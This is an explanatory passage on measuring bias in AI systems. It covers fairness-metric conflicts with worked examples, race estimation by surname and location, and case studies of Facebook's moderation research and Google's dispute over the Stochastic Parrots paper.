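The biases described so far affect whether people get an interview, reach an audience or have a post removed. Researchers call these harms of allocation and distinguish them from harms of representation, such as stereotyping a group or leaving it out. Harms of representation are harder to measure because a story or picture has no correct version to compare it with.

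One approach is to compare generated text with human writing. According to *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), models asked to write in the dialect used its grammar less than real speakers do and relied on stereotypes about how African Americans grow up. Their text was also more positive in tone, so a company that checked only for hostile language would have missed the stereotypes. Models can also erase a dialect without being asked, by replacing a user's dialect with standard English, the behavior that *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) is named after.

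To measure bias in an image model, a team can give it the same prompt many times and count who appears. Suppose the team requests 100 pictures of nurses, and 95 show women, in a country where 88 percent of nurses are women. Women are overrepresented by 7 percentage points compared with the workforce, and by 45 compared with an equal split. Statistics can't determine which comparison is right. A correction can also go too far, as it did in 2024 when Google's Gemini model drew historical figures with implausible diversity. Counting is difficult because invented people can't report their race or gender, so evaluators have to judge by appearance.

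A biased association in a model's writing may or may not affect its decisions. Roy and colleagues measured associations and decisions separately, and they point out that audits often report the associations without checking for an effect on decisions. A fairness team that finds a stereotype can expect a product manager to ask what harm it does, and the team can't answer that by counting adjectives.

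### Why a system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another

Two reasonable measures of fairness can conflict even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose two groups each post 10,000 items on a social network. In group A, 1,000 posts break the rules, and in group B, 500 do. In each group, a classifier catches 80 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless posts.

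| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 1,000 | 500 |
| Harmless posts | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Violations caught (80%) | 800 | 400 |
| Harmless posts flagged (5%) | 450 | 475 |
| All flagged posts | 1,250 | 875 |
| Share of flagged posts that break the rules | 64% | 46% |

The classifier flags group A's posts 43 percent more often only because group A breaks the rules more often. Its error rates are the same for both groups. A gap in flagging rates alone therefore does not prove that a system makes more errors about one group. Sap and colleagues found that one of their classifiers was 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by Black authors offensive as tweets by white authors. To treat that gap as bias, they had to assume that tweets from both groups were equally toxic on average, and they stated this assumption.

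Group B can also complain, because fewer than half of its flagged posts are violations. This share is the classifier's precision, shown in the last row of the table, and for group A it is 64 percent. Suppose an engineer wants to raise group B's precision to 64 percent while still catching 400 violations. The classifier could then flag only 625 of group B's posts, of which 225 would be harmless, so its false positive rate for group B would have to fall from 5 percent to about 2.4 percent. Group A could then object that its harmless posts are flagged at more than twice group B's rate.

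Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the equation behind this conflict:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, PPV is the precision, FNR is the false negative rate (the share of violations the classifier misses), and p is the base rate (the share of a group's posts that break the rules). For group B at 64 percent precision, the right-hand side is (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.36 / 0.64) × 0.80, or about 0.024. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision, at least one of the two error rates must differ between them.

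An imperfect classifier cannot have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates for groups with different base rates. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) extends this result to flagging rates: making flagging rates, error rates or predictive value equal across such groups makes the other two unequal. The exceptions are a predictor that never errs and a trivial one, such as a program that flags everybody. Better engineering can reduce all the errors, and therefore the conflict between these measures, but some conflict remains as long as there are any errors.

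A company therefore has to choose which measure to let differ. Precision and catch rate can both be equal across groups, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes, but only if false positive rates differ. The company could instead keep the false positive rate at 5 percent for both groups and lower group A's precision to match group B's, but then the classifier could catch only 38 percent of group A's violations. Chouldechova thought letting precision differ might be best in at least some cases.

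This result also explains the dispute over the COMPAS program. ProPublica had shown that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The developer replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had reoffended, so a program with equal precision had to have unequal error rates. That does not make the resulting harm acceptable. Chouldechova showed that if judges gave longer sentences to high-risk defendants, Black defendants who would never reoffend would on average serve more time than their white counterparts.

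Which error matters most depends on what happens to the people the system flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts detention decisions, where a false positive locks up someone who would not have offended, with screening tests that lead only to a second look, where missed cases may matter more. In content moderation, an automatic ban resembles detention, while sending a post to a human moderator resembles screening. The same classifier might therefore need a different fairness target if the product switched from one to the other.

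Teams that target a single metric can also improve it without helping anyone. Suppose group A starts posting thousands of extra weather reports that no classifier would flag. Its false positive rate falls because the total number of harmless posts has grown, but the company still wrongly removes the same 450 posts. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes this point about defendants and adds that making predictions worse for a group can sometimes lower its false positive rate.

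### When the labels themselves are biased

All these measures depend on knowing which posts really break the rules. In practice, that information usually comes from labels applied by people, who may be biased. Suppose the workers who labeled group A's posts misread its dialect and marked 300 harmless posts as violations. Then only 700 of the group's 1,000 recorded violations are real. If the classifier has learned the same error and flags 80 percent of the mislabeled posts, it wrongly flags 240 of them in addition to the 450 in the table. Its actual false positive rate for group A is 7.4 percent. The company's test would still show 5 percent for both groups, because those 240 mistakes would be counted as correct flags.

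When labels are biased, equal error rates therefore show only that a system agrees with its labelers equally well for both groups, not that it is unbiased. Sap and colleagues' figures have the same weakness. The real gap between the dialects was probably larger than 46 versus 9 percent, because harmless tweets that the workers had mislabeled could not count as false positives.

Official records can mislead in the same way. Courts know only whom the police caught, not everyone who reoffended, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, a comparison of error rates between groups will be wrong. Having people who speak the dialect relabel a sample of posts costs less than most checks, but the company has to pay for work that may produce unwelcome results.

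### Choosing a measure at work

Textbook measures rarely fit a product exactly. Engineers interviewed by Yan and colleagues in 2022 said they wrote more than five new fairness metrics in a typical project, usually after starting with metrics from an earlier project. They said their first attempts were based on intuition. One said that finding hidden biases required looking carefully and was not fun. Half of the engineers had trouble reusing colleagues' metrics because nobody had written down what the metrics were for.

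Most of the mathematics above concerns two groups, but a recommender system may serve thousands. "I cannot look through thousands of groups," another engineer told the researchers. Many of these groups are small, and chance alone produces gaps between them. A team that ran 1,000 comparisons at the usual 5 percent significance level would expect about 50 false alarms even in a perfectly fair system. The team can require stronger evidence for each gap, but then it will miss real harm to small groups.

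These choices affect how seriously a company takes a finding. All 11 interviewees said their company had a fairness team, and most could decide whether to act on its feedback. One said that removing a single piece of data from a model was usually no problem, but anything that took a lot of work needed a broader discussion. A product manager who dislikes a result can often find another legitimate measure on which the product looks fine. Agreeing on the measure and the acceptable gap before the test, as Microsoft's 2022 rules required, makes that harder. A review by Deng and colleagues describes an early study in which some companies told practitioners to respond to "public calamities", and ideally avoid them, instead of actively searching for bias.

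### Measuring race without race data

People often give a company their gender and birth date when they open an account, but are much less likely to give their race. LinkedIn asks US members about race in a voluntary survey and has answers from about 6 percent. Those who answer may differ from those who don't, so a result for the 6 percent may not hold for everyone else. LinkedIn considered correcting for this statistically but did not think the results would be reliable enough to guide decisions.

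Companies also have reasons not to ask users about race and other sensitive attributes. Users may distrust the question, and privacy rules encourage companies to hold as little sensitive data as possible. The engineers in Yan and colleagues' study had to get data through their legal teams, which told them which sensitive attributes they could not use to build a system. A model built without race data can still be unfair, because it can pick up the same patterns from clicks, names or neighborhoods, and the unfairness is harder to detect if the people testing the model can't see race either.

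Many teams therefore use a proxy attribute, information such as a name, location or activity from which they estimate a person's unrecorded race or gender. Sap and colleagues used dialect, and Facebook's researchers used people's activity on Instagram when they studied how it disabled accounts. LinkedIn uses a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which health researchers developed and which auditors also use to check lenders. It starts with census figures on how people with a given surname describe their race or ethnicity. It then adjusts them according to where the person lives:

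P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The symbol ∝ means the software scales the results for the six census categories to add up to 1. In LinkedIn's made-up examples, a person named Diaz in one California ZIP code has an 81 percent probability of being Hispanic and a 13 percent probability of being white. A person named Johnson in a Puerto Rican ZIP code has an 89 percent probability of being Hispanic, because the location outweighs the name.

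LinkedIn counts Diaz as 0.81 of a person when it computes the average result for Hispanic members, and as 0.13 of a person when it computes the average for white members. This avoids giving anyone a single label, and earlier research had found it more accurate than assigning people to their most likely group.

The estimates still have weaknesses, which Badrinarayanan and colleagues acknowledge. The method assumes that within each racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live, which is often false. Asian Americans named Kim, for instance, may be more common in Los Angeles's Koreatown than elsewhere. The method works less well for young people, perhaps because the census tables date from 2010, and its broad categories can hide groups with distinct problems. The errors can also distort the gap a team is trying to measure. Black people with common surnames in mostly white neighborhoods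 count mainly toward the white average. If a product treats them differently from Black people elsewhere, the comparison will be inaccurate even with a larger sample.

Earlier research that Yan and colleagues cite found that some legal teams saw measuring unfairness as a liability, since a company that has documented unfairness in its product may find it harder to defend itself. Sellers of hiring software do face lawsuits. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues report, a US federal judge ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The legal risk also depends on the product, because US law forbids racial discrimination in recommending people for jobs but not in recommending them on a dating site. Yan and colleagues' own interviewees, however, spoke very favorably of their legal teams.

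The privacy objection is that a company should not guess the race of people who chose not to disclose it, especially if the guesses could leak or be used later to target individuals. LinkedIn tries to reduce these risks by having its responsible AI team hold the race estimates while the product team holds the results of its AI system. The teams exchange encrypted data to compute group averages without either seeing a person's race estimate next to that person's results. The software also randomly changes about 5 percent of the survey answers, so nobody can be sure a particular answer is genuine. LinkedIn deletes the individual estimates after each test and does not use them to change how its systems treat a member.

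LinkedIn lets people opt out if they object to having their race estimated at all, even with encryption. If many people from one group opt out, the company will again be measuring an unrepresentative sample.

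## What happened when Facebook's researchers reported bias?

In mid-2019, researchers at Facebook tested new rules for Instagram, which the company owns. The rules would let software automatically disable accounts for offenses such as bullying and hate speech. The researchers lacked data on users' race, so they inferred it from users' activity on the app. They found that the rules would disable the accounts of users who seemed to be Black about 50 percent more often than those of users who seemed to be white.

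NBC News made the finding public in July 2020, relying on current and former employees who spoke anonymously. The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors* attributes the figure to three of them, two of whom still worked at the company. The researchers had reported the finding to their superiors, whom The Hill describes as managers and Gizmodo's *Facebook Researchers Say Higher-Ups Ignored Their Findings on Instagram’s Racist Algorithm* identifies as Mark Zuckerberg and his top executives. Both articles summarize the same NBC report, so The Hill's more modest version is safer. Neither article mentions a specific recommendation. The researchers seem to have been warning the company about rules it had not yet adopted.

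The employees said their superiors told them to stop all research into racial bias in the account-removal system and not to share the results with colleagues. Instagram did not adopt the rules as tested. It introduced a modified version, which the company did not let its researchers test, according to The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram’s Algorithm Banned Black Users*. The changes may have been a response to the finding and may even have closed the gap, but the researchers, who were best placed to check, could not. Some later press accounts give the 50 percent figure as a measurement of Instagram's live system, but it describes rules that never took effect in that form.

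Alex Schultz, Facebook's vice president of growth and analytics, denied that the company had "ignored research". He said it had set additional standards so that staff would analyze bias in "a rigorous and ethical way". Facebook called the researchers' original method flawed but, Gizmodo notes, did not deny halting the work. A spokeswoman said the company was investigating how to responsibly measure its products along racial lines. That same week, Facebook had announced new teams to study racial effects on its platforms.

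### What can a gap in removal rates show?

The objection to the method has some merit. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by sixteen Facebook researchers including Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Isabel Kloumann, describes their approach to measuring bias. It rejects equal removal rates as a goal for content moderation because groups may break the rules at different rates.

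Suppose the Instagram rules disabled 300 of every 100,000 accounts that seemed to belong to Black users, and 200 of every 100,000 that seemed to belong to white users. Either of these situations would produce the same 50 percent gap:

| | Seemingly Black users | Seemingly white users |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts disabled | 300 | 200 |
| Situation 1: rightly / wrongly disabled | 270 / 30 | 180 / 20 |
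| Situation 2: rightly / wrongly disabled | 180 / 120 | 180 / 20 |

In situation 1, the software is right about 90 percent of the accounts it disables in each group. In situation 2, both groups break the rules equally often, but the software wrongly disables six times as many accounts in one of them. Somebody has to review a sample of the disabled accounts to tell the two situations apart, preferably without knowing the users' race. The ratio also doesn't show how many people were affected, since a 50 percent gap could mean that the software disabled three accounts in every 100,000 in one group and two in the other, or three in every 100 and two.

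Errors in the race estimates could also have made the measured gap smaller or larger than the true one. If a fifth of the accounts in each inferred group really belonged to the other, and the rules disabled 2 percent of Black users' accounts and 1 percent of white users', the researchers would measure 1.8 and 1.2 percent. The rate for Black users would then appear to be 50 percent higher than the rate for white users, when it was really twice as high. But the method could also exaggerate the gap. If it identified Black users partly by their posts about racism, and the moderation software tended to wrongly flag such posts as hate speech, then the users labeled Black would lose their accounts more often than Black users in general.

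Facebook was therefore right that the figure did not prove discrimination, but the figure was still a good reason for a second, better study. The employees say the company told them to stop. In November 2021, more than two years later, the parent company, by then renamed Meta, announced that it would begin estimating users' race to look for unequal treatment. MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently* reports that Meta planned to combine ZIP codes and surnames, much as LinkedIn does, with surveys in which people state their own race. Roy Austin Jr., the company's vice president of civil rights, said that without such data "we can't actually answer that question one way or another."

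Privacy may explain part of the delay. Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes lacked the data to study certain groups because of "unresolved tensions between privacy and fairness." That would be a reason to wait before measuring race across the whole platform, but a weaker reason to forbid staff from discussing a result they already had.

### The "worst of the worst"

The Instagram study was about who gets punished, but Facebook's researchers were also looking at whom the company protected from abuse. They had heard complaints about both for some time. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020), in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, describe an earlier study, Project Vibe, which Black employees had pushed for and mostly worked on alongside their normal jobs. An outside firm interviewed Black users at home in New York, Washington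 and Charlotte. Mark Luckie, a former manager who took part, used the findings to propose partnerships with Black influencers and more Black staff. Three people told him the proposal would not go ahead. He believed the company did not want the study to circulate because it looked so bad. Facebook said it eventually followed up on many of the project's proposals under a new name, starting in February 2019, and shared the analysis more widely in 2020.

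A much larger effort, known as the "worst of the worst" or Project WoW, took a big team from across the company two years. The Washington Post obtained internal documents about it and published its main account in November 2021. In 2019 the researchers asked more than 10,000 Facebook users in an online survey to rate 75 real examples of hate speech. Of the ten posts that users considered worst, five attacked Black people, two attacked LGBTQ people, and three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. Two people told the Post that the researchers expected company leaders to worry about conservatives, so they also sought out white conservatives in Southern states. The results were similar in that group.

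Users' reports in 2019 were consistent with the survey, as 55 percent of the content they reported as most harmful attacked Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people. When the researchers compared the survey ratings with what Facebook's software was catching, they found that it caught insults to white people more aggressively than attacks on any other group. According to one document, roughly 90 percent of the "hate speech" subject to removal consisted of expressions of contempt, inferiority or disgust aimed at white people and men.

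That 90 percent figure comes from a document dated April 2020, two months after executives had made their decision, and the period it covers is unclear. The executives may never have seen it. They could have seen similar evidence, though, in an internal chart from July 2019, described by Gizmodo, that compared what the software removed with what users reported. Attacks on white people made up a larger share of the software's removals than of users' reports, while attacks on Black, Jewish and transgender people made up a smaller share.

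No one had designed the software to favor white people. Facebook's hate speech rules made no distinction between groups, so "white people are stupid" counted the same as a racist slur. The company had also decided not to let software automatically delete many slurs, including some of the worst language, because it couldn't easily tell an attack from friendly use within a group. Mild insults such as "men are pigs" are common, so software that reliably recognizes them will delete a great many. They could make up 90 percent of removals even if the software never mistook a harmless post for an insult.

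Facebook's public figures didn't show any of this. In 2019 the company said its software caught more than 80 percent of hate speech before users reported it. Dwoskin and colleagues describe the measure as a share of the comments that Facebook had determined were hate speech, so an attack that neither the software nor the company's moderators identified would not lower the percentage. The measure also averaged over all targets, so it would have been just as high if most of the comments caught were ones like "men are pigs".

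### What the researchers proposed and what executives approved

In December 2019 the team was ready to present its findings to company leaders, including Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global public policy and Facebook's most influential Republican, and Monika Bickert, who ran content policy. The researchers wanted the software to delete hate speech automatically only when it attacked Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ or mixed-race people. It would still delete direct threats of violence against anybody. Human moderators would review other attacks that users reported. The team hoped to add more groups once it had retrained the software.

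Kaplan and other leaders reviewed the plan in February 2020 and quickly rejected its most substantive changes. Three people told the Post that the executives thought it protected too few groups and would expose the company to criticism. A document prepared for Kaplan also warned that some "conservative partners" might object because they regarded hatred of trans people as an expression of opinion. The executives did approve one part, which was to stop automatically deleting insults to white people, men and Americans. Leaving aside threats of violence, the options for automatic deletion were roughly these:

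| Target of the attack | Existing system | Researchers' plan | What executives approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ and mixed-race people | Yes | Yes, as the priority | Yes |
| Women, Mexicans and other groups | Yes | No, at least at first | Yes |
| White people, men, Americans | Yes | No | No |

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, defended the decision on the grounds shown in the middle row. He said the full plan would have meant fewer automatic removals of hate speech, such as claims that women are inferior. This is a serious objection, because the survey's ten worst posts included violent comments about women and Mexicans, and under the plan similar posts that fell short of a direct threat would have stayed up until someone reported them. Stone also said the plan would have reduced removals of "expressions of contempt about multiracial people", which is harder to understand,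 because the Post lists people of mixed race among the five groups the plan was meant to protect. Perhaps the plan also excluded milder attacks on those groups, in which case both accounts could be right.

The executives could have upheld their objection and still accepted better detection of the most severe attacks, by keeping automatic deletion for women and Mexicans while retraining the software to catch more of the racist posts it was missing. It is uncertain how much of that improvement they refused. When the company told a small group of employees about the first phase in October 2020, the documents still described the project as a plan to better detect the worst hate speech. Only the change for white people, men and Americans was in place, which reduced deletions by about 10,000 a day. The people who spoke to the Post in 2021 regarded the outcome as half-measures that left minorities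 more likely to encounter racist language.

The approved part addressed a real problem. People describing racism often have to mention white people, and the software sometimes deleted what they wrote. Lace Watkins, who ran an anti-racism page with 10,000 members, told Dwoskin and colleagues that she and other Black users wrote "wipipo" to avoid triggering the software. Automatically deleting fewer insults to white people should reduce these mistakes, but the change could not by itself make the software better at finding attacks on Black people.

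Facebook did not share the findings with the outside auditors it had hired in 2018 to examine its civil rights record. Laura Murphy, who led the audit, told the Post that the company had said it did not record which groups hate speech targeted. "Clearly, they have collected some data along these lines," she said. Stone replied that Facebook had approached the audit with "transparency and openness", and pointed out that hate speech had fallen to 0.03 percent of content on the platform. That is a considerable achievement if the measurement is sound, but a single average doesn't show whether Black users saw less hate speech.

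### Fairness Flow, an optional test

The Responsible AI team's more general remedy for unmeasured bias was Fairness Flow, a tool that was supposed to let any engineer measure a model for bias. The team grew out of Quiñonero's Society and AI Lab. When Zuckerberg made bias the lab's priority in September 2018, Facebook was running thousands of models at once, and Hao reports that staff had measured almost none of them for bias.

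The engineer gives Fairness Flow a model's predictions, the correct answers, each person's group, and weights that correct for how the sample was drawn. The tool calculates the model's performance for each group and produces a report explaining the results and how confident the engineer can be in them. It can also repeat the test on a schedule. Before India's 2019 elections, Facebook built a model to find political content that human reviewers should check for interference. Staff used Fairness Flow to see whether the model was equally accurate across languages and regions. If the model had underestimated the risk in one region, that region would have had fewer reviewers.

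The tool can also test the people who label the training data. It compares their labels with those of experts, and separates posts that are hard to judge from posts that labelers judge by a different standard. Bakalar and colleagues do this with a method from psychology called signal detection theory. It assumes that a labeler sees some amount of evidence that a post is bullying, and calls it bullying if the evidence passes a threshold, *t*. The distance between typical harmless posts and typical bullying posts is *d′*, and a larger distance makes them easier to tell apart. Both can be worked out from the labelers' error rates:

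t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of cases into a position on a standard bell curve. Suppose labelers wrongly call 16 percent of group A's harmless posts bullying and miss 16 percent of its real bullying. For group B, the figures are 2.3 percent and 50 percent. Then *d′* is 2 for both groups, so bullying is equally easy to tell from harmless posts in each. But *t* is 1 for group A and 2 for group B, which means the labelers require much stronger evidence before they call a group B post bullying. If bullying is equally common in the two groups, the labelers are acting as if missing a case from group B mattered only about one-seventh as much as missing one from group A.

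Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021) says that the tool can diagnose a problem but not resolve it, and that it doesn't work on every kind of model. Some early members had hoped the lab would become a hub that evaluated AI projects and stopped those that broke its guidelines. Instead, product teams decided for themselves whether to use the tool.

In the final report of the civil rights audit, which Facebook published in July 2020, the outside auditors described Fairness Flow as a voluntary pilot that was not yet available to all teams and that staff had applied only a limited number of times. Product teams could also consult fairness specialists through a service that began in December 2019, but this too was voluntary. The auditors could not say how well either worked, partly because Facebook had not given them full details. They nevertheless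 "strongly" believed that such checks had to be compulsory throughout the company, and that Facebook should regularly test its existing models.

Eight months later, use of Fairness Flow was still optional. Facebook said it aimed to require comprehensive fairness assessments eventually but first needed tools and procedures flexible enough for its many products. That is a reasonable argument against forcing every team to use the same metric, but a less persuasive one against requiring each team to choose a metric and report the result. Instagram had gone further than the rest of the company. Its Equity team was attaching "model cards", summaries that include a bias assessment, to the models used to moderate content, and wanted every Instagram model to have one by the end of 2022.

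Outside researchers were unimpressed. In VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient*, Os Keyes of the University of Washington called Fairness Flow "a very standard process" that Facebook didn't even make everyone follow. Mike Cook of Queen Mary University of London made the more fundamental objection that a model that shows technology job ads mostly to men, because men click on them more, will still pass a test of accuracy. Bakalar and colleagues partly agree. They distinguish whether a model does its job equally well for each group from whether the job itself is fair. Fairness Flow could help with only the first question, and they say the second belongs to the people who set the product's goals and policies.

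### Must a misinformation filter affect both parties equally?

Somebody also has to decide which of the conflicting definitions of fairness the tool should use. "So you have to pick," Quiñonero said in the Gradient Dissent podcast episode *Joaquin Candela — Definitions of Fairness*. Fairness Flow came with four definitions and guidelines on when to use each, but Facebook did not enforce them. According to Hao's investigation, the company's policy staff picked a different definition from the Responsible AI team's.

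According to an example in the team's documentation, a fair misinformation model should flag a larger share of conservatives' posts if conservatives post more misinformation, as judged by public consensus, and a larger share of liberals' posts if liberals do. Kaplan's policy team took fairness to mean that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals, according to a former researcher whose work it reviewed. From 2016, its members checked misinformation models for this by assembling groups of users with largely conservative interests and measuring how each model would affect their posts. They built these groups using some of the roughly 200 traits that Facebook recorded or estimated for each person.

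In one case the model detected medical misinformation and noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. The former researcher told Hao that the policy team blocked it until its developers removed the difference in its effects on conservatives and liberals. He thought this change would leave the model with "literally no impact on the actual problem". This happened before the pandemic. Hao told Hickey in *Karen Hao on Facebook's AI crisis* that the researcher believed a fully effective model could quickly have been adapted to false claims about COVID vaccines.

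An example shows why he thought the model had become useless. Suppose each side publishes 10,000 posts about vaccines, of which 600 conservative posts and 300 liberal posts are false. A detector that catches 80 percent of the false posts on both sides, and makes no other errors, flags 480 conservative posts and 240 liberal ones. The engineers could equalize these numbers by making the detector miss 360 false conservative posts instead of 120, or by making it also flag 240 accurate liberal posts.

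Bakalar and colleagues' method makes the value judgment behind such a change explicit. Let *p* be the probability that a post is false, and *c* the harm of missing a false post compared with the harm of flagging a true one. Leaving the post alone has an expected cost of *c* × *p*, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Flagging is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than this threshold:

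1 / (1 + c)

A company that flags posts at 80 percent certainty is treating a missed false post as a quarter as harmful as a wrongly flagged true one. If it requires 95 percent certainty for conservatives' posts, it is treating a missed false post from a conservative as only about a twentieth as harmful. The difference would be justified only if misinformation from conservatives were about a fifth as harmful as the same misinformation from liberals. A company might have a reason to believe something like that, but Bakalar and colleagues argue that it should then make the choice openly.

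The policy team's concern had some basis. If the people who labeled the training data were quicker to doubt conservatives, the model would flag conservatives too often and still appear accurate. "Public consensus" is also a poor guide when the public is divided. An unequal effect is therefore a good reason to recheck the labels, and those on anti-vaccine claims are relatively easy to recheck because there is medical evidence. But according to the researcher, the policy team demanded that the difference be eliminated, whatever its cause.

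In the Instagram case, accounts that seemed Black fared worse under the proposed rules, and Facebook questioned the method and halted the research. When a misinformation model affected conservatives more, the policy team treated the same kind of evidence as sufficient reason to block the model. Different people may have made the two decisions, and what is known about both comes largely from anonymous employees. But under a consistent standard, Facebook would next have checked in both cases whether the software was making more mistakes about one group.

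In the vaccine case, the people whose work was blocked were the researchers who had built the model, so it is also not a simple instance of executives overruling the Responsible AI team. The team wrote its documentation later, and many of the disputes Hao describes came before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow. Hao's article originally suggested that Kaplan himself had used Fairness Flow. A correction says he had not, but the article still says that members of his team asked for models to be retrained in ways that directly contradicted the Responsible AI team's guidelines.

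Facebook's responses mostly addressed Hao's broader argument that growth took priority over everything else. Facebook (2021) told US senators in written answers that its evaluation of employees "does not turn on any single goal or metric", which is compatible with Hao's report that pay depended partly on engagement. Yann LeCun, the company's best-known AI scientist, accused her on Twitter of neglecting "journalistic fairness", as The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* recounts. Later that year, Clegg's *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) called the central allegation in that newspaper's series, about how Facebook treated its own research, "just plain false". A spokesman told Hao that earlier press reports of similar interventions by Kaplan's team concerned "individual instances" that journalists had mischaracterized. He would not comment on the record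 about the retraining of misinformation models.

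## What happened when ethics staff at Google and Microsoft raised objections?

Facebook's researchers had measured how the company's own software treated different groups, but the best-known disputes at Google and Microsoft were about broader objections. The paper that led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google dealt partly with bias in language models, but it contained no new measurements of a Google product. Google's special review of research papers covered bias among many other subjects. Two other objections were not about algorithmic bias. The Google reviewers who advised against releasing a chatbot were worried about false and dangerous statements, and Microsoft's ethics staff were worried about the livelihoods of living artists.

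### What the "Stochastic Parrots" paper argued

In September 2020, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models, programs that learn to predict words by processing huge collections of text. Simonite reports that two other responsible AI teams had attended and a product manager had led the discussion of ethics, but nobody had invited the Ethical AI team. Google was already using its own model, BERT, to help its search engine interpret long queries. That month Gebru contacted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they began a paper with five other people, four of them at Google.

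*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reviewed earlier research and reported no new experiments. The title comes from the paper's claim that a language model strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning", much as a parrot repeats sounds. Later models have solved mathematical problems that were new to them, which makes this description hard to defend, but the paper's argument about bias doesn't depend on it.

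That argument starts with the people who write the training text. To train GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of Reddit's US users were men and 64 percent were under 30. In surveys of Wikipedia's contributors, at most 15 percent were women or girls. Harassment drives some people off large websites, and web crawlers are less likely to find the smaller sites where they go instead. Engineers then filter the text. For one large collection, they discarded every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them related to sex. This removes pornography, but also pages on which gay men use a word such as "twink" about themselves. A bigger collection made in this way will not necessarily be more representative.

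Bender and colleagues cite several studies in which models had learned such patterns. BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Several models showed more bias against people who belonged to two disadvantaged groups than the results for each group alone would suggest, as the face-analysis programs in *Gender Shades* had done with darker-skinned women. Bender and colleagues also warn that when a language model is part of a program that sorts text, its biases could affect decisions about people who don't know the model is involved.

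Testing a finished model may not reveal whether it is biased, because researchers often use other software to judge its writing, and that software can be biased too. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences about deaf people and 1,000 about hearing people, and 20 in each set are abusive. A scoring program flags all 40, but also wrongly flags 50 harmless sentences about deaf people and 10 about hearing people. The researchers would count 70 abusive sentences against 30 and blame the language model for a bias in the scoring program. Researchers also have to decide in advance which groups to check, and most of the studies that Bender and colleagues cite started from American categories of race and gender.

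Bender and colleagues mainly recommended collecting only as much text as people could properly document, and budgeting for that work from the start. This would have limited the size of the models at a time when Google was trying to build more powerful ones. A product team can often reduce a gap between two groups without giving up its plans, but they were questioning the plan itself. The paper included evidence of bias, but it also raised broader ethical objections to the energy used in training, the research effort that large models took away from other approaches, and the ease with which fluent text could fool people.

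### The order to withdraw it

Gebru told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, about the paper in October, and he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it." She also told the communications department. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email in which she wrote that she had asked more than 30 researchers for comments and had alerted public relations and policy staff before the writing began. The authors got internal approval and submitted the paper to a prominent conference on fairness and technology.

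In November, Gebru was called into a video meeting with about two and a half hours' notice. Megan Kacholia, the vice president who ran the meeting, told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names by November 27, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru recalls hearing that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the objections and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it.

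Simonite's description of the document relies on Gebru's memory and the notes she took at the time. Its criticisms were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak. It also included a claim that Google had designed all its uses of language models to avoid the problems described in the paper. If that was true, Google could have answered the paper by publishing the evidence. The document contained no suggestions for specific edits. Gebru wrote a six-page response asking how to revise the paper, and the following Monday Kacholia asked her to confirm that she would follow the original order.

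On Tuesday, December 1, Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave the company, after taking time to make sure her team could cope.

She sent the second email to an internal mailing list for women and their allies in Google Brain, the AI lab that housed her team. She described the order to retract the paper and accused the company of silencing marginalized people. She also told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity "because it doesn't make a difference", and suggested looking for ways to pressure the company's leaders from outside.

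### Did Gebru resign?

Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions. She wrote that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects" because parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Google cut off Gebru's access to her work account while she was on vacation. Gebru announced on Twitter that Dean had fired her for her email to the list, according to NDTV.

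Dean gave staff a different account. He wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and had said she would otherwise leave and "work on an end date". He told them that Google accepted "her decision to resign", and the company has continued to say that she resigned.

Both sides agree that Gebru offered to leave if Google refused her conditions. But she had proposed to settle the date later, and Google ended her employment immediately and gave her conduct as the reason, which an employer doesn't need to do if it is only accepting a resignation. "Fired" therefore describes how the job ended better than "resigned" does, though "resigned" is a fair description of her conditional offer.

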